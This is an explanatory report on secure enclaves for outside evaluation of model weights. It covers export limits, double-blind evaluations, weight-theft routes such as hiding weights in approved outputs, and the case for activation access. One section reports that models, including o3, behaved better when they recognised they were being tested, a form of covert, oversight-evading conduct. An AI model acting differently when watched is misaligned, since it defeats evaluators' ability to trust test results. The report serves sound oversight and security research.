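# Controlling what researchers can export from an enclave holding model weights

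## What a weight-holding enclave is and what leaves it

A large language model consists mostly of numbers called weights. Training adjusts them from random starting values until the model predicts text well, and the model then computes every answer from them. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it freely, for instance by training away its refusals to help with dangerous requests. The developer cannot recall the copy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore keep the weights of their leading models to themselves and sell access to the models' answers.

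Outside researchers, such as university scientists, government institutes and independent evaluators, want to test what developers claim about safety. They often need more than a model's answers, because some of the evidence is in the numbers the model computes while producing them. An enclave is a protected computing environment where researchers can use the model's weights without being able to take them away. For their work to be useful to anyone, some of it has to leave the enclave. An export is any data that passes from the enclave to the researcher or the public. It may be a single percentage, a folder of conversations or billions of numbers copied from inside the model. All of these depend on the weights, so each can carry some information about them.

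### Why developers guard weights

The most obvious reason is cost. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) puts the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars, a 2024 estimate that is surely too low for today's models. The paper also cites national security and the danger of misuse.

Model weights can leak when researchers receive the files themselves. In 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers without restricting access to the model itself or to the data and software beneath it, and the full model, including its weights, appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*).

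Researchers are only one route by which weights could leave an enclave. A 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research institute RAND described 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and five levels of security against them, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a co-author's firm. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a Financial Times story in which two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level three, which keeps out criminal gangs but not skilled hackers working for a government. If a foreign intelligence service can already take the weights from a company's servers, strict rules on researchers' exports will not stop it, though they still matter against weaker attackers.

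### How a researcher works inside

OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tried the procedure in 2024 with the UK's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the steps. The small public model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's private test questions. The researcher first received mock versions of both, with the same structure but invented contents, and used them to write evaluation code. The researcher then submitted the code and policies on how the real assets could enter the computation and who could see the output. After staff at both organisations had reviewed and approved the submission, the model and the questions were sent, encrypted, into the enclave, where the code ran. The researcher received the result, and the enclave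 shut down, deleting whatever remained.

The whole exercise took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the assets, running the code and delivering the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds. The rest was spent on people reaching agreement, even though the test was tiny and everyone was on the same call.

The enclave's chip encrypts everything in memory, so even the company renting out the machine cannot read it. The chip also produces an attestation, a signed report of which software the enclave is running, which each party can check before sending in anything valuable. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, point out that the encryption does not help if the software inside copies data out. The enclave will run an approved program even if that program prints the weights, so the protection depends on someone checking either the code before it runs or the output before it leaves.

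The 2024 pilot relied on checking the code. When a researcher exploring a model cannot specify the output beforehand, the check has to come later, at an airlock. The researcher submits code or queries, the computation runs inside the enclave, and the researcher asks to export some of the output. The airlock holds that output until a person or a program releases or refuses it. The enclave can also have a data limit, which caps the bytes that may leave in a given time, and a query budget, which caps how many inputs the researcher may run or how many outputs they may keep.

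Airlocks of this kind are still mostly designs. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a "governed egress pipeline" to limit what an evaluator could extract. It calls the underlying hardware ready for production, but the layer that would expose a model's internals to evaluators still has to be built and tested. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has got somewhat further. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report that it ran a model of about 744 billion parameters inside an enclave, with software attached to copy out internal numbers. This setup reduced the model's speed by about a third, so speed does not look like the main obstacle. McCann-Sayles and Verma write for Tinfoil, the company that supplied the enclave platform.

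### The arithmetic of a model

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words about four characters long. For each token it holds a list of intermediate numbers, the activations, and passes them through a series of layers. In its simplest form a layer computes

h′ = f(Wh)

where h is the list of activations coming in, W is a matrix of weights, and f is a simple fixed function such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Real layers contain several such matrices, plus a step that mixes information between tokens.

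After the last layer, one more matrix turns the activations into logits, the scores for every possible next token:

z = Wh

This W has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts logits to probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The model picks its next token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

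Researchers who study a model's internals often train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input and detects whether the model represents some property, such as the falsity of a statement. Probes are usually linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a learned number and add up the results. A linear probe therefore consists of one number per activation, sometimes plus a constant.

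A gradient is a list of rates of change. During training, a number called the loss, L, measures how badly the model predicted the text. The gradient contains ∂L/∂w for every weight w, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly, so it has as many entries as the model has weights. Researchers can also take the gradient with respect to the input, which shows which parts of a prompt mattered most and has far fewer entries.

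An adapter changes a model's behaviour without rewriting its weights. The common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), replaces a matrix W with

W + BA

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. Training changes only B and A. If W has 16,384 rows and 16,384 columns, it holds 268 million numbers. Give B eight columns and A eight rows, and the two together hold 262,144, about a thousandth as many.

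### What each export weighs

The calculations in this report use a hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters (individual weights) stored at one byte each, so its weights fill 1 terabyte (TB). Its hidden width, the number of activations per token between layers, is 16,384, and its vocabulary has 200,000 tokens. Exported values take two bytes each.

| Export | Contents | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | One number | A few bytes |
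| Transcript of 2,000 tokens | About 8,000 characters | About 8 KB |
| Activations for one token at one layer | 16,384 values | 33 KB |
| Linear probe | 16,384 values | 33 KB |
| Logits for one token | 200,000 values | 400 KB |
| Adapter | Millions to hundreds of millions of values | Tens to hundreds of MB |
| Full gradient | 1 trillion values | 2 TB |
| *The weights, for comparison* | *1 trillion values at one byte* | *1 TB* |

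The adapter's size depends on how many matrices it covers. At the dimensions given above, an adapter covering 200 matrices is about 105 MB. The gradient is twice as large as the model only because each of its values takes two bytes and each weight takes one.

Researchers usually want activations or logits for many tokens. Saving a single layer's activations for every token of a 2,000-token transcript takes 66 MB. Doing so for a thousand transcripts, an ordinary amount of data for training probes, takes 66 GB, about a fifteenth of the size of the weights. Saving the logits for every token of one such transcript takes 800 MB, a hundred thousand times the size of the text.

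However, a file's size is a poor guide to its danger, because a file too small to hold a large model can easily hold the number of layers or a sentence describing a training trick.

### Levels of access

Evaluators usually sort access into three levels. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines them as follows.

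- **Black-box access** lets the evaluator send queries and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning, but none of its internals.
- **Grey-box access** adds a limited view of the internals, such as logits and some activations, and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further) on the evaluator's own data.
- **White-box access** gives full access to activations, gradients and logits, and lets the evaluator define the loss used in fine-tuning.

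Hurel and colleagues also count reading the weights as white-box access. Most outside assessment is done with far less access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that it still relies mainly on public information and publicly available products.

These definitions describe what an evaluator can access, and outside an enclave, being able to access something is nearly the same as being able to take it. Inside an enclave, a program could read every activation in the model, which is white-box access by any definition, and export only the word "yes" or "no". This difference affects how to read existing risk ratings. Hurel and colleagues, whose project had Google's support and drew on 39 experts, rate read access to internals as a high risk for model theft and plain querying as a medium one, though they call the ratings indicative. The high rating is mainly due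 to the risk of someone copying the weights out directly, which a working export control is meant to prevent.

### Three harms

The worst outcome is theft of the complete weights. The thief then has a working copy of the model with all its abilities, and can remove its safeguards and pass it on. For the example model, the thief would have to get a terabyte out, openly or disguised as other data, or less if the weights can be compressed.

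Leaking part of the parameters or architecture is a lesser loss, but it is much harder to prevent by counting bytes. Recovering such details from a model's outputs is called extraction. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators with grey-box access could work out a model's hidden width from its output probabilities, and McCann-Sayles and Verma note that even the size of the weights can be highly sensitive. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* says that the ideas behind a model are not contained in any one file, and that some could leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A competitor who learns them still has to train a model, but may save a good deal of time and money.

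The third harm, copying of capabilities, does not require the weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's outputs to give it similar abilities. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the three US agencies accused six China-based companies of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. OpenAI's earlier complaint against the Chinese company DeepSeek concerned automated queries through OpenAI's ordinary API. An enclave adds to this danger only to the extent that it releases something ordinary customers cannot get, such as logits or unedited reasoning.

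Hurel and colleagues call both stolen weights and distillation "model theft". For export control, it is better to separate them because the remedies differ. A data limit greatly hinders someone trying to remove a terabyte of weights but does little to hinder someone collecting 8 KB transcripts for distillation.

### Three kinds of exporter

A careless researcher exports too much without meaning any harm. A log file might list the dimensions of every matrix, or a results folder might contain a forgotten copy of an adapter. Hurel and colleagues give the example of an Anthropic contractor that left a folder open to anyone online. The folder contained guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models. Automatic checks for file type and size should catch many of these mistakes, since nobody is trying to get around them.

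A dishonest researcher deliberately tries to take data out of the enclave that should stay inside. US prosecutors have charged a former Google employee with economic espionage and theft of trade secrets about the company's AI data centres, and an outside researcher could have the same motives. Such a researcher knows the rules, can write code that looks like research, and can hide data in files that a reviewer expects to see.

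The last case is an honest researcher with a compromised account. In 2025 attackers stole login tokens belonging to a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce customer records, then used them to copy large volumes of data. Salesforce's systems accepted the tokens as valid. Background checks on researchers don't prevent this kind of attack, because the intruder is the one requesting the export. Hurel and colleagues add that accounts left active after a project ends give an attacker more time. However, an intruder may know little about the research and request exports that make no sense for it, which would give an attentive reviewer a better chance of catching them than of catching a dishonest insider.

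### Three positions on what to let out

People who favour enclaves disagree about the rule at the boundary, and most of their proposals come down to one of three positions.

1. Only results that both sides agreed on in advance should leave, as in the double-blind evaluations that Trask and colleagues ran on a Google model.
2. Researchers should get the model's internals and export enough of them to do serious work, because, as Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues, models that can tell when they are under test make evidence from outputs alone unreliable.
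3. Researchers may see a great deal, but the channel out should be too narrow for the weights to fit through in any useful time, an idea that *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone* applies by giving auditors a screen and a keyboard and no other way to move data.

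## The case for releasing only results agreed in advance

Under the strictest rule, a researcher and a developer agree on a computation before it runs, and only its result leaves the enclave. Tinfoil (2026), an enclave company, calls this a "verifiable clean room". The auditor provides the test and the developer provides the weights. Each keeps its own material private, and both get cryptographic proof of what ran. OpenMined describes its PySyft software similarly, saying that researchers send their code to wherever the data is and get back only the results.

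Trask and colleagues explain the idea with a puzzle from cryptography, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without disclosing their bank balances. One of them starts an enclave with an open-source program that takes both balances, outputs who has more, deletes everything and shuts down. Both check the program before entering their balances. Each learns a little about the other's balance from the answer, but both accepted that when they agreed to the program.

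Agreeing on results in advance appeals to developers because nobody has to inspect a folder of activations afterwards and judge whether a clever person could reconstruct something from it. Instead, reviewers read a program whose output has a known form. Suppose the program runs 1,000 test prompts and returns the number that the model answered harmfully. There are 1,001 possible results, so the output carries at most log₂ 1,001, or about 10 bits. The example model's weights fill 8 trillion bits, so smuggling them out through the score would take about 800 billion runs. But 10 bits are enough to reveal the number of layers, so the developer still has to check that the program really computes a score.

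### Secrets other than the weights

The serving code, the program that runs the model, reveals how the model is built even without the weights. For a layer that computes h′ = f(Wh), the code contains the function f and the shape of W, but none of the numbers in W. A competitor can add up the shapes to get the model's size, then estimate what it costs to run. If the weights were the only secret, approving code would be fairly easy, because the developer could show everyone the serving code.

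*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* explains why developers keep such details secret. Better designs let a developer reach the same performance with less computing power, and the paper cites an estimate that such progress halves the amount needed about every eight months. One improvement, FlashAttention, is a faster way to compute the step that mixes information between tokens, with a claimed speedup of 7.6 times. OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture in its 2020 paper but withheld GPT-4's in 2023, citing "the competitive landscape". Developers also guard their sampling procedures, which use extra computation to improve a model's answers. They withhold details of their safeguards because those details would help people get around the safeguards.

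Some motives for secrecy are less respectable. A developer that hides which version an evaluator tested can submit one version for testing and sell another. Keeping training data secret can also help it avoid copyright claims. The paper suggests giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would let evaluators check whether the tested model is the one on sale without learning anything about how either works.

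Evaluators have secrets to protect too. If their test questions end up in a model's training data, the model's score partly measures memory. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of such leaks for roughly half of 31 models. Evaluators may also want to hide their methods. *Ensuring mutual privacy* gives the example of Volkswagen, whose cars detected the official emissions test from steering wheel position, speed and other clues, and ran with weaker emission controls the rest of the time.

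The paper puts the conflict in set notation. Let P_M be what the model's owner wants to keep private and R_E what the evaluator needs to know from the owner. Let P_E and R_M be the same for the opposite direction. The two sides have a mutual privacy problem when

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

The evaluator and the owner of the weights each need something the other wants to hide. The strict rule, which allows only results agreed in advance to leave the enclave, addresses this by letting a program use both sides' secrets and release only an answer computed from them. This works when the evaluator needs the answer but not the secrets themselves.

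### The evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite

In August 2026 Google announced that outside evaluators had tested one of its private models in a double-blind evaluation, in which neither side sees the other's material. Until then, according to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), either the evaluators risked showing Google their questions or Google risked exposing its weights.

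The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a lightweight member of Google's Gemini family. AVERI, a non-profit institute for auditing AI, tested it on prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts are designed to get a model to help with weapons, cyberattacks, violent crime and self-harm, among other things. They came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts, designed to draw out content harmful in Singapore's context.

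Trask and colleagues set out the procedure, which runs on PySyft:

1. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. In return it can switch the enclave off, but it gets no other privilege. The operating system inside has no keyboard, screen or remote login, so an administrator cannot go in and change the software later.
2. Each party asks the enclave for an attestation and compares it with the software it expects to find. The attestation includes an encryption key that the enclave created on starting up, which ties the connection to the software that the parties have just checked.
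3. Either party can supply a mock version of its model or test, as in the 2024 pilot. If the model takes ordinary text prompts, it may be enough to name the standard interface.
4. The developer uploads the weights and serving code, and the evaluator uploads the prompts and evaluation code, all over encrypted connections.
5. Each party reviews the other's code, with any secret passages blacked out, and approves or rejects it. The enclave runs the code only if both approve.
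6. The enclave releases the result to the party or parties named when the code was submitted, and then shuts down.

Step 5 requires people to approve code that they cannot fully read. Trask and colleagues' solution relies on secret code being made of small, public operations. A model written in PyTorch, a public library for building neural networks, is a private arrangement of public functions, such as one that adds two tables of numbers. A function that only adds numbers cannot send data anywhere, but one that starts a web server can, so the parties use an allow-list of functions that neither contact the network nor write data anywhere it could leave from. A tool called syft-restrict confirms that the blacked-out passages call only functions on the list. The evaluator then knows that the hidden code cannot send the prompts out, without knowing what it computes. *In Enclave Verification of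 Privacy Compliance* addresses the same problem with a system called DEFLECTION, which checks a secret program against a data owner's privacy rules without exposing the program.

The method has a weakness on the developer's side, because evaluators can also black out code. An allow-list blocks unapproved exports from the enclave, but weights could still leave inside an approved result. Hidden evaluation code could fill its list of "scores" with weights using only copying and multiplication. The developer therefore has to either see the part of the code that produces the output or fix the output's size and format in advance. PySyft provides a place for such rules. OpenMined's *Syft Code Policies* explains that each submitted function comes with an input policy and an output policy, which cover the privacy and verification of inputs and outputs.

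### What AVERI received

The paper is inconsistent about what left the enclave. Its overview diagram shows the enclave sending "aggregate metrics" to the evaluator, presumably figures such as the percentage of harmful answers. But the description of the experiment says AVERI encrypted and decrypted both the prompts and the outputs, and its staff evaluated the outputs. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses. Most likely, the diagram shows the general scheme, and in this test AVERI's staff received and read the model's answers. The paper reports no scores and does not explain who graded the answers to Singapore's prompts.

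The enclave could have released much less. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, a group of specially tuned AI models normally grades the answers, and these models could in principle run inside the enclave too. The official test has 12,000 private prompts in each language. At 8 KB per transcript, a full run would produce 96 MB of text. A safe-or-unsafe grade for every answer would take 1.5 KB, and an overall percentage would take a few bytes.

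The difference hardly mattered to Google here, since its customers can already collect answers from the same model. It would matter more for an unreleased model, or for a version without safeguards, whose answers about weapons might be dangerous in themselves. The pilot also shows how loose a condition "agreed in advance" can be, since Google agreed that the answers could leave without knowing what they would contain, and it never saw them.

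### How far the pilot got

The 2024 pilot put nothing at risk, because GPT-2 and the biology questions were both public. Trask and colleagues report that the researcher could also see the model's whole architecture. *Ensuring mutual privacy* criticised the pilot for exposing the architecture and for covering only benchmarking. The 2026 evaluation was also a benchmark test, but it involved real secrets on both sides, and Google did not have to show all its code.

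Google disclosed less of its code than the method requires. Gemini's serving software uses proprietary functions, and rewriting it with open-source ones was too big a job for the project. AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code or rely on an allow-list for the rest, and it accepted the setup knowing this. This put the evaluators at risk, because their prompts passed through code they could not fully check. Google's own software posed no extra danger to its weights. The pilot is better evidence that a developer can protect its model during an outside test than that evaluators can protect their questions from the developer.

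Google's role in the verification adds to this imbalance, because its services signed and verified the attestation report. The operating system's source code is open, but outsiders cannot reproduce individual builds because that requires private signing keys. An enclave is supposed to protect its users unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude against them. Here the cloud provider also owned the model being tested, so the evaluators had to place some trust in the company they were evaluating.

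Larger models add another risk because they have to run on many chips. In their account of the 2024 pilot, Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of communication between chips in a large cluster could leak proprietary information about a model. That information would get out without approval from any code review, and an output policy would not stop it. The pilot used a single NVIDIA H100 chip with 80 GB of memory, but the example model would need at least 13 just to hold its weights.

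Trask and colleagues again found that the main bottleneck was the human work of legal agreements and code review. After the 2024 pilot, participants asked for something as simple as the lock icon that browsers show for a secure connection. The 2026 paper still lists this as a long-term goal.

### Research without a fixed question

A rule that releases only agreed results suits tests whose questions are already known, but much research is exploratory. Someone who suspects a model of concealing what it knows might look at its activations on a few hundred prompts, notice an odd pattern in one layer, change the prompts and look again. They cannot specify the final measurement at the start, because each look determines what they will measure next. They may also miss things they did not think to ask about. For example, a count of harmful answers will not show that the harmless ones all contain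 the same strange phrase. Mock models do not help with this, because their contents are invented. This is a serious objection for anyone who thinks that safety research depends on studying models' internals.

The best reply is that researchers can work in rounds, submitting a program, getting a small result, and using it to write the next program. Researchers already study private systems by sending in questions. *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, a case study on the UK government's website, describes a server onto which companies load information about the algorithms in their products. An outside researcher can then send the server a research question without seeing that information. Researchers could also explore first on a model whose weights are public, and bring only finished programs to the enclave. That would work for anything the two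 models have in common, but not for behaviour found only in the closed one.

Rounds are slow if people have to approve each one. At the 2024 pilot's pace, a hundred rounds would take about 45 hours, and a company with real secrets at stake would probably review the code more slowly. The parties could save time by approving a family of programs at once. For example, they could allow any linear probe on any layer, provided that only its accuracy leaves the enclave. The researcher could then try thousands of probes without asking again, but could not examine the probes themselves.

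Another way to speed things up is to put an AI investigator inside the enclave. *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, a forum post from July 2026, proposes running an open-source language model in an enclave to make repeated checks on a lab's internal practices. A similar system might read transcripts and activations, investigate anything suspicious, and send out one of several verdicts that both sides had agreed on. But the list of verdicts would still omit anything its drafters had not foreseen, and someone would have to check a longer written report before release.

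Working in rounds also shows the developer where an investigation is heading, because a company that approves each program can guess what the researcher suspects. Blacking out code hides this only partly. But the developer's involvement can be useful. According to a statement quoted in *Ensuring mutual privacy*, after the evaluator now called METR audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic concluded that it could have helped the auditors find concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach.

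The small results also add up. A hundred scores of 10 bits each total 1,000 bits, which is tiny compared with the weights but enough to describe the model's main dimensions. Reading the code protects against deliberate misuse of this kind, as long as reviewers consider the programs together.

A more basic problem arises when researchers need more than a score and ask for the activations behind it. The two sides can also agree in advance to release those. But the developer then has to judge whether a detailed file is safe to release, which the strict rule was meant to avoid, and must do so before the file exists.

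## The case for giving researchers model internals and fuller exports

Supporters of deeper access think that a score agreed in advance leaves out too much. A model may give harmless answers throughout a test because it is hiding an ability or has recognized the test, and the answers would not show this. The evidence would be in its reasoning or activations. They also argue that developers can provide this access safely through an interface that supplies activations, gradients or logits on request without exposing the weights.

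### What outputs leave out

Much of the argument goes back to Casper and colleagues' *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Charnock and colleagues cite it to support the claim that black-box methods are unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch a model to different behaviour. An evaluator who can only send prompts has to find the trigger by chance. With the example model's vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, there are 8 quadrillion possible three-token triggers. Gradients make the search easier because they show which changes to a prompt push the model towards the unwanted behaviour. An evaluator who can change activations can try to produce the behaviour directly, and may not need to find the trigger. Charnock and colleagues note that such methods have proved most useful on models with public weights, which researchers can study without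 restrictions.

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) draws on a review of published research and interviews with AI researchers about the access they needed. Some researchers had dropped research agendas, including work on behaviours that only the most capable models show, because they lacked a suitable model. Interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model arrives at its answers, often required both reading and changing the model's internals.

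However, they found that sending prompts and reading answers was enough for many evaluations at the time. The "research API" they recommended would offer logits, control over how the model picks tokens, fine-tuning, stable versions and families of related models. Its core features did not include activations or gradients. In 2023, the case for giving evaluators a model's internals depended partly on future progress in interpretability. The researchers they interviewed thought interpretability could become very valuable for safety testing if its methods matured, but disagreed about how likely that was.

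### Models that recognise a test

The newer evidence concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use and behave differently. In a May 2026 post written with AVERI, Apollo Research describes an experiment it ran with OpenAI to measure how often the model o3 took covert actions, such as withholding information it should have reported. When the researchers removed the parts of o3's reasoning that mentioned a possible test, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The starting rates probably differ because researchers can remove such reasoning only from transcripts that contain it.

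The two results agree, which is good evidence that o3 behaved better when it thought it was in a test. The size of the effect is less certain, because removal changed the rate by 11 points and insertion by about 6, and cutting sentences out of a chain of reasoning might disturb it in other ways.

Apollo presents this experiment as part of a case for white-box access. It required the model's raw reasoning and a way to restart the model from an edited version of that reasoning, which ordinary customers do not get, but it did not require reading activations. To repeat the experiment in an enclave, researchers would need to export only the rates of covert action, though anyone checking the edits would also need transcripts.

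The evidence for reading activations comes mainly from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Mythos Preview. According to Apollo, Anthropic found unspoken evaluation awareness in 6.5% of cases and spoken awareness in 0.8%. It used two tools for this. One was a set of probes, built by comparing the model's activations on contrasting sets of prompts. In the simplest version of this method, a researcher averages the activations for prompts that look like tests, does the same for prompts that look real, and subtracts:

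v = mean(h_test) − mean(h_real)

The score for a new activation list h is v · h, the weighted sum that any linear probe computes. A high score suggests the model is treating the situation as a test.

The other tool was an activation verbaliser, a language model that describes activations in words. In one design, a partner model tries to rebuild the activations from the description, and training rewards both models when the result is close to the original.

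*Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's findings, gives the full breakdown by conversational turn:

| Result | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| No awareness found | 83.0% |
| Ambiguous | 9.4% |
| Awareness in activations only | 6.5% |
| Awareness in the text only | 0.8% |
| Awareness in both | 0.3% |

The internal tools found awareness in 6.8% of turns and the text showed it in 1.1%, with turns where both did counted in each figure. But the tools missed nearly three-quarters of the turns in which the model openly mentioned a test, and there were more ambiguous turns than clear cases of awareness. Reading activations is therefore useful alongside reading a model's reasoning, but a poor replacement for it.

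To repeat this measurement, researchers would need to run code that reads activations inside the enclave, but they would only need to export the five percentages. To check the verbaliser's judgement, they would also need to export its written descriptions. These are short, but a description good enough to rebuild activations from must contain a lot of information about them. To train new probes outside the enclave, researchers would need to export the activations themselves.

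Anthropic also suppressed the internal representation of evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview and in the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased. This is an example of steering, which means changing activations while the model runs. If v has length 1, a researcher can remove whatever part of h lies along it:

h′ = h − (v · h)v

The rest of the computation continues from h′. Here the researcher needs permission to write to the activations as well as read them, but the result is again only a pair of rates, and the list v can stay inside the enclave.

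In June 2026 Anthropic reported that a later model, Mythos 5, also showed significant evaluation awareness that it did not always put into words. These are a developer's measurements of its own models, and in January 2026 Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on any closed model. Apollo proposes parity, meaning that outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what a developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that they do not need it. At a minimum, Apollo also wants evaluators to have access to raw reasoning, fine-tuning, intermediate activations and versions with fewer safeguards. Apollo tests models for developers and would benefit from these rules, but parity still seems reasonable, because without it a company can base a safety claim on evidence that nobody else can collect.

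The general concern has wide support. In a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call for evaluations that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, backed by secure access for independent third parties.

### How much access counts as appropriate

Charnock and colleagues define three levels that combine access to the model, information about it, and time to study it. Each level includes everything in the one above it in the table.

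| Level | Model access added | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, raw reasoning, versions from during training, versions without refusals, safety filters switched on or off | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, choice of sampling method, log-probabilities, responses of safety filters | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
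| AL3 | Full activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning with a custom loss, direct access to safety filters | More than 20 business days | Very large jumps, or cases where the decision to release depends on the results |

Log-probabilities are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. They let an evaluator measure directly how likely an answer is, without sampling the model hundreds of times. Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 today without much risk. Developers have often provided much less than that. Outside evaluators, for instance, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

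Charnock and colleagues are slightly inconsistent about activations. They list viewing activations as a form of grey-box access, but AL2, their grey-box level, does not include it. An evaluator promised "grey-box access" should therefore ask exactly what that covers.

The three levels correspond to three standards in the European Union's code for developers of the most capable general-purpose models: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commits developers who sign it to giving their "model evaluation teams" adequate access. Under Appendix 3.4, this access includes, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, logits and reasoning, as well as the model version with the fewest safeguards. Developers must also consider the security risks of such access and protect against them.

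That clause covers more than a company's own staff, because Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to give independent external evaluators adequate access "pursuant to Appendix 3.4". Apollo describes the clause as applying to in-house evaluators, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) also treats the list as applying to outsiders. Appendix 3.5 allows two exceptions. A developer does not need external evaluators if its model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model whose risks are acceptable. It also does not need them if it searched early and still failed to appoint anyone qualified, but it must then allow for the added uncertainty when judging whether the model's risks are acceptable.

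The terms are narrower for monitoring a model after its release. Under Measure 3.5 (in the edition at artificialintelligenceact.eu), external evaluators get the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the reasoning of both where available. The measure does not mention activations, gradients or logits.

Even before release, a developer could argue that activations are not "appropriate" for a particular test. The glossary defines the word as "suitable and necessary" for the purpose, which is open to dispute. Charnock and colleagues place activations beyond the state of the art, while Apollo wants the EU to count them as part of it. Apollo's position has become easier to defend because signatories must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to limit deception by models during tests. A developer that reads activations for this purpose would struggle to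 argue that the method is too experimental for outsiders.

Some clauses of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* affect exports, although it doesn't list what evaluators may take away. Appendix 4.3 recommends limiting the rate of output to prevent theft of a model's parameters. Appendix 3.5 forbids developers from undermining external tests by storing or analysing the tests' inputs or outputs without the evaluators' express permission. A developer that inspected every file at an airlock would be analysing those outputs, so it would need permission or an independent reviewer. One possible compromise is a "clean team", Brundage and colleagues' term for staff who can see confidential material but have no part in competitive decisions.

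### Building the interface

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is the most direct attempt to allow this kind of access while protecting the weights. Its "glass-box" design is for finding suppressed abilities, covert mechanisms and dangerous knowledge that a developer has not fully removed. The model runs inside an enclave, and evaluators study it through a standard "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface", which exposes signals useful for analysis but not the raw parameters. An export pipeline then limits what evaluators can extract from those signals.

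*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* also describes three deployment layouts that distribute trust differently, in the hope that more developers will accept one of them. The choice of layout matters because whoever controls the interface can decide what evaluators see, and whoever controls the export pipeline can block an embarrassing result. The instrumentation layer has not been built or tested, so no measurements yet support the claim that it would limit extraction. The paper therefore proposes a small pilot facility.

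Pour Demain's enclave trial covered some of the same ground. McCann-Sayles and Verma list four functions in the think tank's proposed system:

- capturing activations
- steering
- recording which of a model's specialised parts, called experts, process each token
- computing gradients with respect to the input

The list leaves out weight gradients, which would take up 2 TB for the example model. Input gradients take up 33 KB per token.

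The trial used *vLLM-Lens*, an open-source tool from the UK's AI Security Institute that has run on models of up to a trillion parameters. It so far handles only the residual stream, the activations passed from layer to layer. That is enough for probes and steering, but supporting expert records and input gradients would take more work.

The reported slowdown of about a third compares an instrumented model inside an enclave with the same instrumented model outside one. The instrumentation itself slows the model much more. In one set of timings, a run took 0.445 seconds with ordinary software, 1.567 seconds with the instrumentation tool attached, and 2.168 seconds with the tool inside an enclave, which is almost five times the ordinary figure. Most of the extra time arises because the tool switches off a shortcut that lets the chip replay a recorded series of operations. McCann-Sayles and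 Verma think engineers could keep the shortcut for every layer except those under study. Even the slower speed would be tolerable for research, though not for a service with millions of users.

The trial therefore supports the claim that researchers can read a large model's internals inside an enclave, but it did not test how much data a dishonest researcher could take out. Charnock and colleagues warn that activations and gradients make it easier to reconstruct parts of a model. An interface that hides the weights does not remove that risk if it releases enough data computed from them.

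### Which methods need an export

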